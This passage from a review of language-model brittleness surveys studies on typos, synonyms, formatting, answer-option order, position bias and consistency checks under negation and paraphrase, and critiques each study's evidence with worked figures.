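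The evidence that fragmentation itself causes the errors is mixed. In a set of 4,160 cases, answers were more likely to become wrong when typos fragmented the prompt more. A controlled comparison on 500 problems gives weaker support. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with keyboard noise and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, a gap of ten problems that could easily be chance. It scored 68.2% with letter swaps, although it scored 42.0% with swaps at the same rate in the main experiment.

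Zhuo and colleagues tested fragmentation more directly by making every character of a GSM8K problem a separate token, without changing any letters. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Llama 3.1 8B lost 13 points, but it lost 28 in Zhu's main experiment, where a tenth of the words had swapped letters. Altered numbers account for some of those 28 points, and the two studies used different prompts. Even so, wrong letters seem to reduce accuracy more than extra tokens do.

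One of Zhu's own tests supports this. Scanner-style errors, which replace a character with one that looks similar, fragmented words more than letter swaps did. Yet Llama 3.3 70B solved 91% of GSM8K problems with scanner-style errors, against 79% with swaps and 95% with clean text. The researchers conclude that fragmentation does harm only when the fragments are rare in the model's training data.

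Some models can still answer questions when their input is mostly noise. To stop people from pasting online exam questions into chatbots, Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible characters after every visible one. A person sees a normal question, but the model also receives the invisible characters. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score on GSM8K fell from 94.4% to 88.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and to 70.6% with three. Qwen3-30B did much worse, scoring 57.5% with one and 2.2% with three. The Llama models could barely handle the noise.

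In *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues studied truthfulness signals, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that differ between true and false statements. These signals weakened as a statement's wording became less like the text the model was familiar with. This suggests that a typo or an odd synonym can disrupt how the model represents a fact, as well as how it processes the question. However, a weaker signal doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

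### Synonyms

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of word changes with grammatical changes. It covers 23 models, with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. It uses 15,858 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 SQuAD questions, whose answers the model must find in a passage. The third benchmark, AMEGA, has 135 open questions about clinical cases, which an LLM judge scores against medical guidelines.

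Llama 3.3 70B generated the synonym variants. It was instructed to replace words with suitable synonyms, preserve the meaning and keep specialist terms. For SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged.

For the grammatical variants, a parser (a program that labels the parts of a sentence) first worked out which changes each sentence allowed, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Llama then rewrote the sentence with one of those changes, keeping the words the same as far as possible. These were the average drops:

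| Benchmark and measure | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in percentage points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, overlap with the right answer (F1) in percentage points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms caused a highly significant drop in scores for 22 of the 23 models, according to McNemar's test. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

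The MMLU result is weaker evidence of brittleness because the synonyms may have made the questions harder. In the researchers' example, a question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The rewriter changed the right option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit" and "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing", despite the instruction to keep specialist terms. A psychologist would probably still choose the right option, but a student who had learned the theory by name might not, and that mistake wouldn't show that the student was brittle. The paper doesn't describe any human check of how often the synonyms made questions harder.

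Spoiling a small share of the questions could explain the whole drop. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 86.1% on the original questions and lost 9.7 points. If the model guesses among four options whenever a question is spoiled, spoiling about 16% of the questions would lower its score by about 9.8 points (0.16 × (86.1 − 25)).

The pattern across models fits this explanation. The models with the highest scores tended to lose the most accuracy, and the ranking on MMLU hardly changed. But real brittleness could produce much the same pattern, because a model that already scores near chance has little accuracy to lose. For the same reason, I would not conclude much from the finding that larger models are less robust on MMLU.

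 On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models generally lost less than smaller ones.

Brittlebench also points to a smaller effect. Human raters gave about 98% of its paraphrases one of the top two marks on a five-point scale. When the paraphrases changed word choice, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.08 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.83. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU. The two studies used different benchmarks and prompts, but the gap is likely also due to Kostić's rewriter changing the answer options as well as the questions. GPT-5 lost 4.83 points in Brittlebench, but it lost about as much from most other changes to the text, so its weakness isn't specific to synonyms.

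In Kostić's data, SQuAD probably gives the better estimate because the rewriter had to preserve the answers. Synonyms hurt performance there only slightly more than grammatical changes did.

### Formatting

Much of the interest in formatting goes back to FormatSpread, which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. The method measures the spread in a model's accuracy across prompt formats that differ only in details such as capitals, spaces, separators and option numbering. According to Kostić and colleagues' summary of the results, the spread was significant on a range of multiple-choice and classification tasks, whatever the size of the model.

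Later results are more mixed. Hua and colleagues showed that crude scoring can produce much of the apparent difference in scores between prompt templates. Romanou and colleagues found that padding did little harm to Claude Opus 4.5, and even the most damaging kind lowered GPT-5's score by only 0.77 points. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points, or 27.3 when the prompt also included worked examples. The smaller Qwen3 4B lost about 7 points with or without the examples, so size alone doesn't predict the damage.

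Leading commercial models therefore seem fairly robust to padding, at least on multiple-choice questions. The effect of replacing prose with bullets is less clear, because Brittlebench does not include that change among its 15.

### Whether reasoning helps

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, might help it notice and correct a typo. Romanou and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.5 prompts with typos, missing stopwords or extra spaces. Performance fell by an average of 2.79 points without chain of thought and 2.38 points with it. The improvement is statistically significant but tiny. Both drops are smaller than those in the main Brittlebench results, perhaps partly because the researchers left out questions where their program couldn't extract an answer.

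Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI. They ran it with reasoning switched off and again at high effort, on 100 questions from each of their four benchmarks:

| GPT-5.4 | Clean | Keyboard noise | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| High reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage because early misreadings carry through more steps. The evidence for this is thin. Under keyboard noise, the difference between results with and without reasoning is 23 answers out of 400, and most of it comes from HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, reasoning halved the drop from 16 points to 8. Letter swaps lowered GSM8K scores by 23 points with reasoning and 15 without, but a model that reasons carefully from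 an altered number will also be marked wrong.

Reasoning is more useful when the text is so corrupted that the model has to decode it. With an invisible character inserted after each visible one, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of GSM8K problems in its ordinary mode and 57.5% in its reasoning mode. When Zhuo and colleagues told the model to remove the noise first, its accuracy in ordinary mode rose to 66.0%. Showing it one worked example of the clean-up raised accuracy to 78.8%.

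Rewriting can also lower accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B repair misspelt BoolQ questions before answering them, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

### Real words and technical terms

Some typos form another real word. "I came form the station" is easy to understand, and a reader would still give the same answer to a question that contained it, so this typo makes a fair test of lexical brittleness. But when "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" becomes "The patient is now allergic to penicillin", nothing in the sentence reveals the mistake, and the correct treatment may change. Because this typo changes the situation, as 8:53 does in the bus question, the tester should either write a new answer key or drop the variant.

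Real-word errors may do little harm when the intended meaning is still clear. Zhu and colleagues replaced words with others that sound the same, as speech recognition software sometimes does. These errors cause no fragmentation. Llama 3.3 70B scored within 3 points of its clean accuracy on both BoolQ and GSM8K, but with 100 questions per benchmark, differences that small could be due to chance.

Spell-checkers can turn an obvious typo into a hidden one by choosing the wrong dictionary word. In Zhu's tests, spell-checking recovered some of the accuracy lost to keyboard noise but made the results worse after letter swaps.

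Synonyms raise a similar problem in technical fields. In everyday speech, people often say "weight" when they mean "mass", but the words have different meanings in physics. An 80-kilogram astronaut still has a mass of 80 kilograms on the Moon but weighs about a sixth as much as on Earth. A model should therefore give different answers when a physics question asks for the astronaut's weight instead of mass.

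A precise term may help a model even when it doesn't change the correct answer. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 12,000 instructions, each in its original form and in ten rewritten versions, and had an LLM judge score the replies. Specialist terms were unusually common in the instructions whose replies scored both high and consistently. For example, they contrast the ambiguous "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters". The link is only a correlation, and scores near the top of a 100-point scale have less room to vary anyway. Adding specialist terms to prompts also made scores on coding tasks more consistent, but the researchers added instructions about format and method at the same time.

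The Maslow question shows that telling a rewriting model to keep technical terms is not enough to protect them. A tester can give the model a list of words it must not change, then ask a specialist to answer a sample of the variants without seeing the originals. If the specialist's answers no longer match the key, the synonyms have changed what the questions mean.

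## Structural brittleness in order and arrangement

A model is structurally brittle if its answer depends on the order of parts of its input when that order carries no information. The parts may be the options of a multiple-choice question, the worked examples in a prompt, the premises of an argument or the members of a set. Moving a phrase within a sentence, such as putting "at 8:10" first in the bus question, is a borderline case, because larger rearrangements of the sentence count as restatements.

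Most language models process each option of a question using only the text before it, whereas a person can look back and forth between the options. The model therefore processes "Yes" in position C in a different context from "Yes" in position A, even though the question is the same.

### Reordering the options

To test the bus question, a researcher keeps the letters A, B and C in place and rearranges the three texts beside them. For each version, the researcher matches the letter the model gives to the text beside it, because a model that consistently chooses "Yes" has to change its letter when "Yes" moves. A model that replies A every time is changing its answer whenever the text beside A changes.

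A question with $k$ options has $k!$ possible orders, which is $k \times (k-1) \times \dots \times 1$. Three options have 6 orders, four have 24 and ten have more than 3.6 million. Cyclic rotation needs only $k$ versions. With four options the orders are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, where each letter stands for one of the original texts. Every text appears once in every position, so a preference for one position can't favour any text overall.

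Rotation keeps most neighbouring texts together, though. The second text comes straight after the first in three of the four orders, so a model that reacts to such pairings may look steadier than it is. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) adds the four rotations of the reversed order, for eight orders in all. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) reports a sign of this problem. On questions with up to ten options, averaging a model's answers over a full set of rotations still left its worst-case accuracy 8.7 points below its average, compared with 7.8 points for averaging over eight random orders.

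Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) ran one of the early tests of how the order of answer options affects a model's performance. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, they found that reordering the options reduced performance by between 13% and 75%.

### A model that falls back on the first option

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions and always picks the first option on the other 20. A researcher tests it with the options in all four rotations. Each of those 20 questions has its right answer first in exactly one rotation, so the model gets it right one time in four. The table shows the model's accuracy for two possible arrangements of the right answers to those 20 questions in the original test.

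| Right answers to the 20 unknown items | Original order | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 | Rotation 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the positions | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| All in first position | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 85% |

With an even spread, accuracy is the same under every rotation. But the model answers only 80 items correctly under all rotations, so its worst-case accuracy is 80%, and the other 20% of items switch between right and wrong. With the uneven spread, the model looks perfect on the original test.

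*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a case from a social bias test in which a model can answer or abstain. Using one fixed order instead of all three rotations changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the items.

The made-up model has a position bias, a general preference for one position. Khan and colleagues measure this bias by how far a model's choices depart from an even spread. The 80 known answers fall equally on the four positions and the other 20 all fall on the first, which gives shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The first position is 15 percentage points above an even 25%, and the skew is 0.15.

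Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, had the same skew of 0.15 in Khan and colleagues' tests, but its answer changed under at least one of the eight orders on 77% of questions, compared with 20% for the made-up model. A single habit of that size can't explain so many flips. The model was only 49% accurate, and on many questions the order probably changed a weak guess. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) states that a model's answers may depend on order even when it has no position bias, although a model whose answers never depend on order has no such bias. For this reason *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) treats the flip rate and the skew as separate quantities.

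### Position or letter

A model that always picks the first option may be favoring either the position or the letter A, because ordinary prompts always put A first. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions from scientific literature chose D, the last option, on 22 of 50 questions. Moving the answer texts between letters and taking a majority vote raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%. But D stayed last throughout, so this could not distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the position.

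To separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, a researcher has to move or replace the letters. Zheng and colleagues (2024) concluded that the letters matter more. According to Ovcharov's summary in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), they found that 20 models preferred particular letters, giving extra probability to the letter tokens.

Ovcharov's own results suggest the opposite. The test used four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges but hid the question text, which left the models little information to answer from and made their biases easy to see. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, picked the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. It picked the last option far more often, and that rate varied more with the label, from 41.5% with Latin letters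 to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits. Ovcharov concludes that the bias depends mainly on position and secondarily on the label.

However, relabelling doesn't fully separate the effect of the label from that of position. The Cyrillic А and the digit 1 also normally come first, so a model that avoids any opening label would produce the same figures. Listing the options as C, A, D, B would be a better test, and according to *GYROval*, Zheng and colleagues did move the letters between positions. Both results may be right for the models concerned. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) gave models deliberately meaningless questions and found that some relied on position, some on the label, some on the pattern of right answers in the worked examples, and others on a combination of these.

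Ovcharov also tested how much the content of the options matters by placing the right option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores content, its accuracy with the right option in a given position equals the rate at which it picks that position, so the four accuracies add up to 1. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the right option first to 65.0% with it last, but the four figures added up to 1.43. It strongly favoured options near the end of the list, but still recognised some right answers from their wording. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed almost no position preference, and its four figures added up to 2.01.

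### Position bias in recent models

Position bias is hard to measure in a very accurate model. If the made-up model knew 98 of the 100 answers and picked the first position on the other two, its skew would be 0.015, too small to distinguish from chance with so few questions.

In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on five MMLU subjects with the answer options in every possible order. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Leading models score above that range on MMLU, so Tamba argues that finding no bias in them means it can't be measured there, not that it is absent.

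The upper limit makes sense, but the lower one doesn't always hold. Khan and colleagues measured a clear skew in a model that was 49% accurate. When they stored the model's parameters at much lower precision, its accuracy fell to 35% and the skew rose to 0.53. Both limits also depend on the number of questions, since a larger sample could detect smaller biases. Tamba's 24,000 replies cover only 50 questions per subject and model if each question was asked in all 24 orders.

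Harder tasks leave more room for errors, and studies of them have found biases in different directions. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models that check answers to five-option questions about videos. The weakest model drifted towards the early options and the capable ones did not, but even the leading models picked the last option too rarely. In Ovcharov's test, Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option too often. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it used to judge paired replies. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that bias towards certain answers was strongly related to whether the test had leaked into a model's training data, and that option position had a relatively minor effect.

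### Long lists and chains of decisions

The effect is much larger in decision models, which are language models adapted to choose from a list. They return a probability for each option instead of text, quickly enough to sort customers' requests or pick the next action of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task step by step. Another program usually supplies the list, and the order of the options may vary between calls. Every decision model tested in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* had a position bias.

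Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models, including TypeSafe AI's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. They divided each model's worst-case accuracy by its average accuracy to find the share of its accuracy that it kept under reordering. This share ranged from 35.8% to 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

The share fell with longer lists. On CLINC150, where the model has to identify what a customer wants, OpenAI's model kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2% with 151. But Liu and colleagues tested as many orders as there were options, so the model also had 151 chances to fail instead of 4. A model with an independent 0.5% chance of error in each order would get about 98% of items right in every order with 4 orders, and 47% with 151. So the drop alone doesn't show that a single reordering does more harm in a longer list. The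 flip rate between pairs of orders would be a better measure, since extra orders don't inflate it.

Sensitivity to order also builds up over several decisions. Liu and colleagues tested the ten models on 190 tasks of at least five steps each from Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks. By the fifth step, eight models had a worst-case success rate less than half their average. For Mammoth 27B, the most robust model in the earlier tests, the worst-case rate fell from 88.8% of the average at the first step to 53.8% by the fifth. Raising 0.888 to the fifth power gives 0.55, so a constant risk at each step is enough to explain the decline.

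Worst-case figures assume that every step goes badly. The chance that two orders lead to different sequences of actions better reflects ordinary use, and it is also high. By the tenth step, it was above 50% for nine models and 46.6% for the other. A 6% chance of diverging at each step would produce the 46.6% figure.

Liu and colleagues estimated how strongly their own model favoured each position and adjusted its probabilities to compensate, but the average gap between its mean and worst-case accuracy rose from 10.4 points to 12.5. They infer that the effect of order varies mostly from question to question, which fits the large number of flips in Khan's small model. Averaging the answers over eight random orders cut the gap to 3.5 points but took eight times as much computation.

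A design change called tree attention removed the gap. The model processes each option with the question but without access to the other options, and every option starts from the same position number, so the model has no information about their order. The version trained with tree attention averaged 67.9% accuracy, the same as the ordinary version.

### Worked examples, premises and sets

A researcher can test whether order matters by shuffling the worked examples in a prompt and leaving the final question in place. Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the same examples could produce good or poor results depending on their order. Such a test should also control which answers the examples contain. If the last three examples all have the answer B, a model may repeat B because of the pattern. The finding by Nowak and colleagues suggests that some models use this kind of clue.

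The premises of an argument can also come in any order. "Every bus from Mill Street stops at the hospital" and "The number 12 leaves from Mill Street" imply that the number 12 stops at the hospital, whichever comes first. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) found that models reasoned best when the premises appeared in the order the reasoning uses them. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and those that reason at length before answering may well be less sensitive to order.

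Sets are the clearest case because their elements have no order. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven open-weight models whether a word or number belonged to a small set. They built 22 sets of four elements, such as the suits of a pack of cards, and tried every order of each set. They also varied the wording and wrote some of the questions as Python code. The models answered more than 60 million prompts.

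Accuracy was high, from 94.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5 32B, but some orders caused errors. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contained "East", but answered incorrectly for (Hearts, Spades, Clubs). For a few percent of the queries, the answer changed with the order of the set. This is well above the overall error rate, partly because a four-element set has 24 possible orders and an error in any one of them is enough to make the answers differ. The errors are still striking on such a simple task, and they also occurred in the Python versions.

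Some models did better when the set came first in the question and others when the element did, and for some the difference was large. Every prompt required a one-word answer, which left no room for written reasoning. The study therefore shows how these models perform when they answer immediately, and a model that checks the list element by element might do better.

### Sentence patterns and subjects

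The arrangement of a sentence can also mislead a model that has learned to associate that arrangement with a topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of word classes such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both follow this template, and in the paper's opening example a model answered "France" to both.

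To study the fault under controlled conditions, the researchers, at MIT and other institutions, gave OLMo-2 models extra training on 21,606 examples. Each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on facts in the usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the shares of facts it completed correctly were:

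| Version of the sentence | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The first row shows the structural failure, where the model completes the same fact less than half as often when the sentence follows a pattern it has learned to associate with another subject. The borrowed sentences also use different words, so the pattern may not be the only cause. When Kostić and colleagues changed the grammar and kept the words, their models lost less than 2 points on MMLU on average, but those models had no special training that tied patterns to subjects.

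Antonyms make the experiment a change test because they alter the sentence's meaning and the old answer no longer follows. The model still gave that answer 93% of the time. With random words, the three OLMo-2 models gave the correct answer only 13% to 24% of the time in the familiar pattern. That is less often than Zewe suggests in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, the MIT News account of the study, which reports that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. A correct answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not typical of the results.

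Evidence from models without the extra training is mixed. OLMo-2 7B, tested on whether tweets are positive or negative with synonyms in the instructions, scored 85% with the usual patterns and 48% with patterns from elsewhere. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, scored 33% on the same test with either set of patterns. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Maverick's score fell only from 84% to 81%.

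### Order effects without a right answer

Researchers can test for order effects even when nobody can say which answer is correct. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models what a government should do in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. If position has no influence, a model's choices should be spread evenly over the positions, whichever options it favors.

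| Subject | Number of options | Share expected for each position | Furthest from the expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 5 | 20% | 16.5% |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| Arms control | 2 | 50% | 65.3% |
| Proliferation | 2 | 50% | 50.2% |

Jensen and colleagues conclude that answer order is not a major cause for concern. That seems fair for most of the results but generous for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the second option in 65.3% of its replies on arms control. A model would produce about that figure if it took the second option regardless of content in 30% of its replies and split the rest evenly. The even split between positions on proliferation is weak evidence that position has no influence, because the models recommended non-proliferation almost every time and position had little chance to affect the choice.

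An even spread can also hide flips that cancel out. In one of the political science studies in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Jev compared pairs of items in both orders. Its average lean towards either position was only 0.003 on the probability scale, yet reversing the order changed the winner in 8.5% of pairs. Repeating identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4% of cases, so noise explains little of the effect of order.

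All five runs of the nuclear benchmark agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, but each run had both a new order and a fresh random choice of words, so the results don't separate the effect of order from noise. Rerunning some of the prompts in a fixed order would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise.

### When order carries meaning

Reordering a text tests for structural brittleness only if its meaning to a reader stays the same. If a bus stops at the bank, then the hospital, then the school, swapping two of the stops changes the route, so the test becomes a world-model case and needs a new answer key. Order can also matter in a list of priorities. Swapping the aims in "keep the cost down, then keep the journey short" may change which bus is the right choice. Events in a timeline can be reordered safely if they are dated. "The bridge closed in 2019" and "The ferry started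 in 2021" can appear in either order, but without the dates a reader will probably assume that the first event mentioned happened first.

Questions about position are also hard for models in their own right. According to *The Position Curse*, models that can find one fact in a very long text still fail to retrieve the last few items of a short list. A wrong answer about the second-to-last stop may therefore mean that the model can't count from the end rather than that it ignored the change of route.

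Some answer options also depend on their order. "All of the above" has to come last, and "Both A and B" changes meaning if the options it refers to move. Opinion scales usually run from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and a random shuffle destroys a sequence that helps people read them. Reversing the scale keeps the sequence. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI changes the messages that people send through it, reversed its scale as a check, and its overall rate moved only from 0.570 to 0.584. For judges that give numerical scores, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) instead rearranges the scale so that every score appears equally often in every position. This cancels position bias but presents the scores in orders that a judge would rarely meet in practice. Comparing the normal scale with its reversal avoids that problem, though it can't detect a preference for the middle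 position, because the middle option doesn't move.

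## Semantic brittleness in restatements that mean the same

A model is semantically brittle if its answers conflict when someone restates a question in a way that takes some reasoning to recognise. A dictionary is enough to show that "departs" can replace "leaves", which makes that swap a lexical change. No dictionary entry shows that "Will she be on time?" and "Will she be late?" need opposite answers. The reader has to infer that from the whole question. There are five common ways to restate something like this:

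| Restatement | Original | Restated | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will she be on time? | Will she be late? | Opposite |
| Contraposition | If Anna catches the number 12, she will be on time. | If Anna is late, she did not catch the number 12. | Same |
| Converse relation | The hospital comes after Mill Street. | Mill Street comes before the hospital. | Same |
| Free paraphrase | Will she be on time? | Does the 8:10 get her there by quarter to nine? | Same |
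| Translation | Will she be on time? | Arrivera-t-elle à l'heure ? | Same |

Contraposition is easy to confuse with swapping the two halves of the sentence. "If Anna is on time, she caught the number 12" doesn't follow from the original, because she might have taken a taxi.

Negation changes the right answer from yes to no even though nothing about the bus has changed, so the tester has to reverse the model's second answer before comparing it with the first. Negation also exposes a model that answers yes to everything.

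### Finding errors without an answer key

If a model labels both "It will rain in Leeds tomorrow" and "It will not rain in Leeds tomorrow" as true, one of its answers is wrong, and a tester can tell without waiting for the weather. The same is true if it labels both as false. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this form of metamorphic testing to questions whose answers people can't yet check or can't check reliably, such as forecasts and legal decisions.

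The same logic applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2, so the two errors must total at least 0.2, whatever the correct probability of rain is. If it is 0.7, for example, the second answer is too high by 0.2, and if it is 0.6, both answers are too high by 0.1.

Someone who trusted both numbers would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so this person would spend £1.20 to get £1 back.

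Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. They treat the model's probabilities as the prices of a market maker, who adjusts prices as people bet, and they calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the event and $q$ the probability it gives to the opposite. The score is

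$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

For 0.7 and 0.5, the square roots are 0.592 and 0.387, and $V$ is about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as a failure when $V$ is at least 0.01, which is roughly its value for 0.5 and 0.6. An error of the same size gives a higher $V$ near 0 and 1. For example, 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but their $V$ is about 0.057.

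When a model fails a consistency test, the result doesn't show which answer is wrong. A model can also pass with inaccurate answers. For example, a model that gives every event a probability of 50% passes every negation test, because its probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 100%.

### Forecasts

Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to forecast the answers to 175 questions and their negations. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 on 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. They also wrote three paraphrases for each of 104 questions. The largest gap between forecasts for the same question was more than 0.2 on 30.8% of questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and 12.5% for GPT-4. They repeated the identical question four times to check for randomness, which accounted for less than a fifth of these large gaps.

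Some of the test pairs may not have been exact restatements. In one pair, the first question is whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below half "by 2035", but the wording in the paraphrase is "before 2035". A fall during 2035 could count under the first wording but not the second. Fluri and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some that describe different events.

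They were more careful with their negations. The negation of "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" asks whether half or less will be women. If it asked only about less than half, the right answer to both questions would be no for a Senate with exactly 50 women.

Paleka and colleagues tested later models on ten rules of probability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of negation pairs built from prediction-market questions and 52% of those built from news articles. This test counted much smaller gaps as failures than the GPT-4 test did, so these rates don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4. It failed paraphrase pairs about as often (56% and 53%), so the word "not" doesn't seem to have been its main difficulty.

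Consistency under negation is a poor guide to accuracy. Across the models, failures on negation pairs rose with forecasting error on the prediction-market questions (a correlation of 0.60) but fell with it on the news questions (−0.36). Failures on a rule about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain if the wind changes, tracked forecasting error much more closely, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. This rule is harder to satisfy by accident, although the correlations may only reflect that better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

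Adjusting inconsistent forecasts after a model has made them has limited value. Paleka and colleagues built a system that prompts a model with related questions and adjusts its forecasts until they fit together. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent under the rule the system applied, but they were not reliably more consistent under other rules or more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that examining the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts before reconciling them improved both consistency and accuracy. A conflict may mean that the model left something out of one line of reasoning, and adjusting the numbers alone can't recover it.

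### Negation in newer models

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements of negation. They tested the decision model Jev and the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B, which they ran with reasoning switched off. Each of their 160 items has three possible labels. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that the label did not apply, for a total of 480 pairs of questions.

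They measured Qwen's probabilities in two ways, using the probability of "yes" as the first word of its reply and a probability that it wrote out.

| Model and method | Average distance of the total from 1 | Yes to both | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

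When Qwen gives both statements the same answer, that answer is nearly always no under one method and usually yes under the other. Much of its apparent trouble with negation therefore comes from how the researchers read its answers. But the written probabilities still conflict, so the choice of method can't explain all of the trouble.

Li and colleagues also described the same outcome without the word "not". If the possible labels are A, B and C, "not A" is equivalent to "either B or C". Jev's probabilities for these two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation error. Some of the negation error may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Rerunning identical questions would produce an error of only about 0.013, so noise doesn't explain all of it.

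The leading models seem to handle simple negation much better. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that simple sums were correct in nearly all cases for seven current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with a typical error of 0.02 or less for each model.

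Potash then gave the models a harder kind of restatement. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a factory will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. A model can estimate the chance of closure directly. It can also estimate it in two cases, one where the source is careful and one where it is careless, and weight each case by how likely it is. With the correct figures, the second route gives

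$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307,$$

which is also the correct direct answer. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the two routes.

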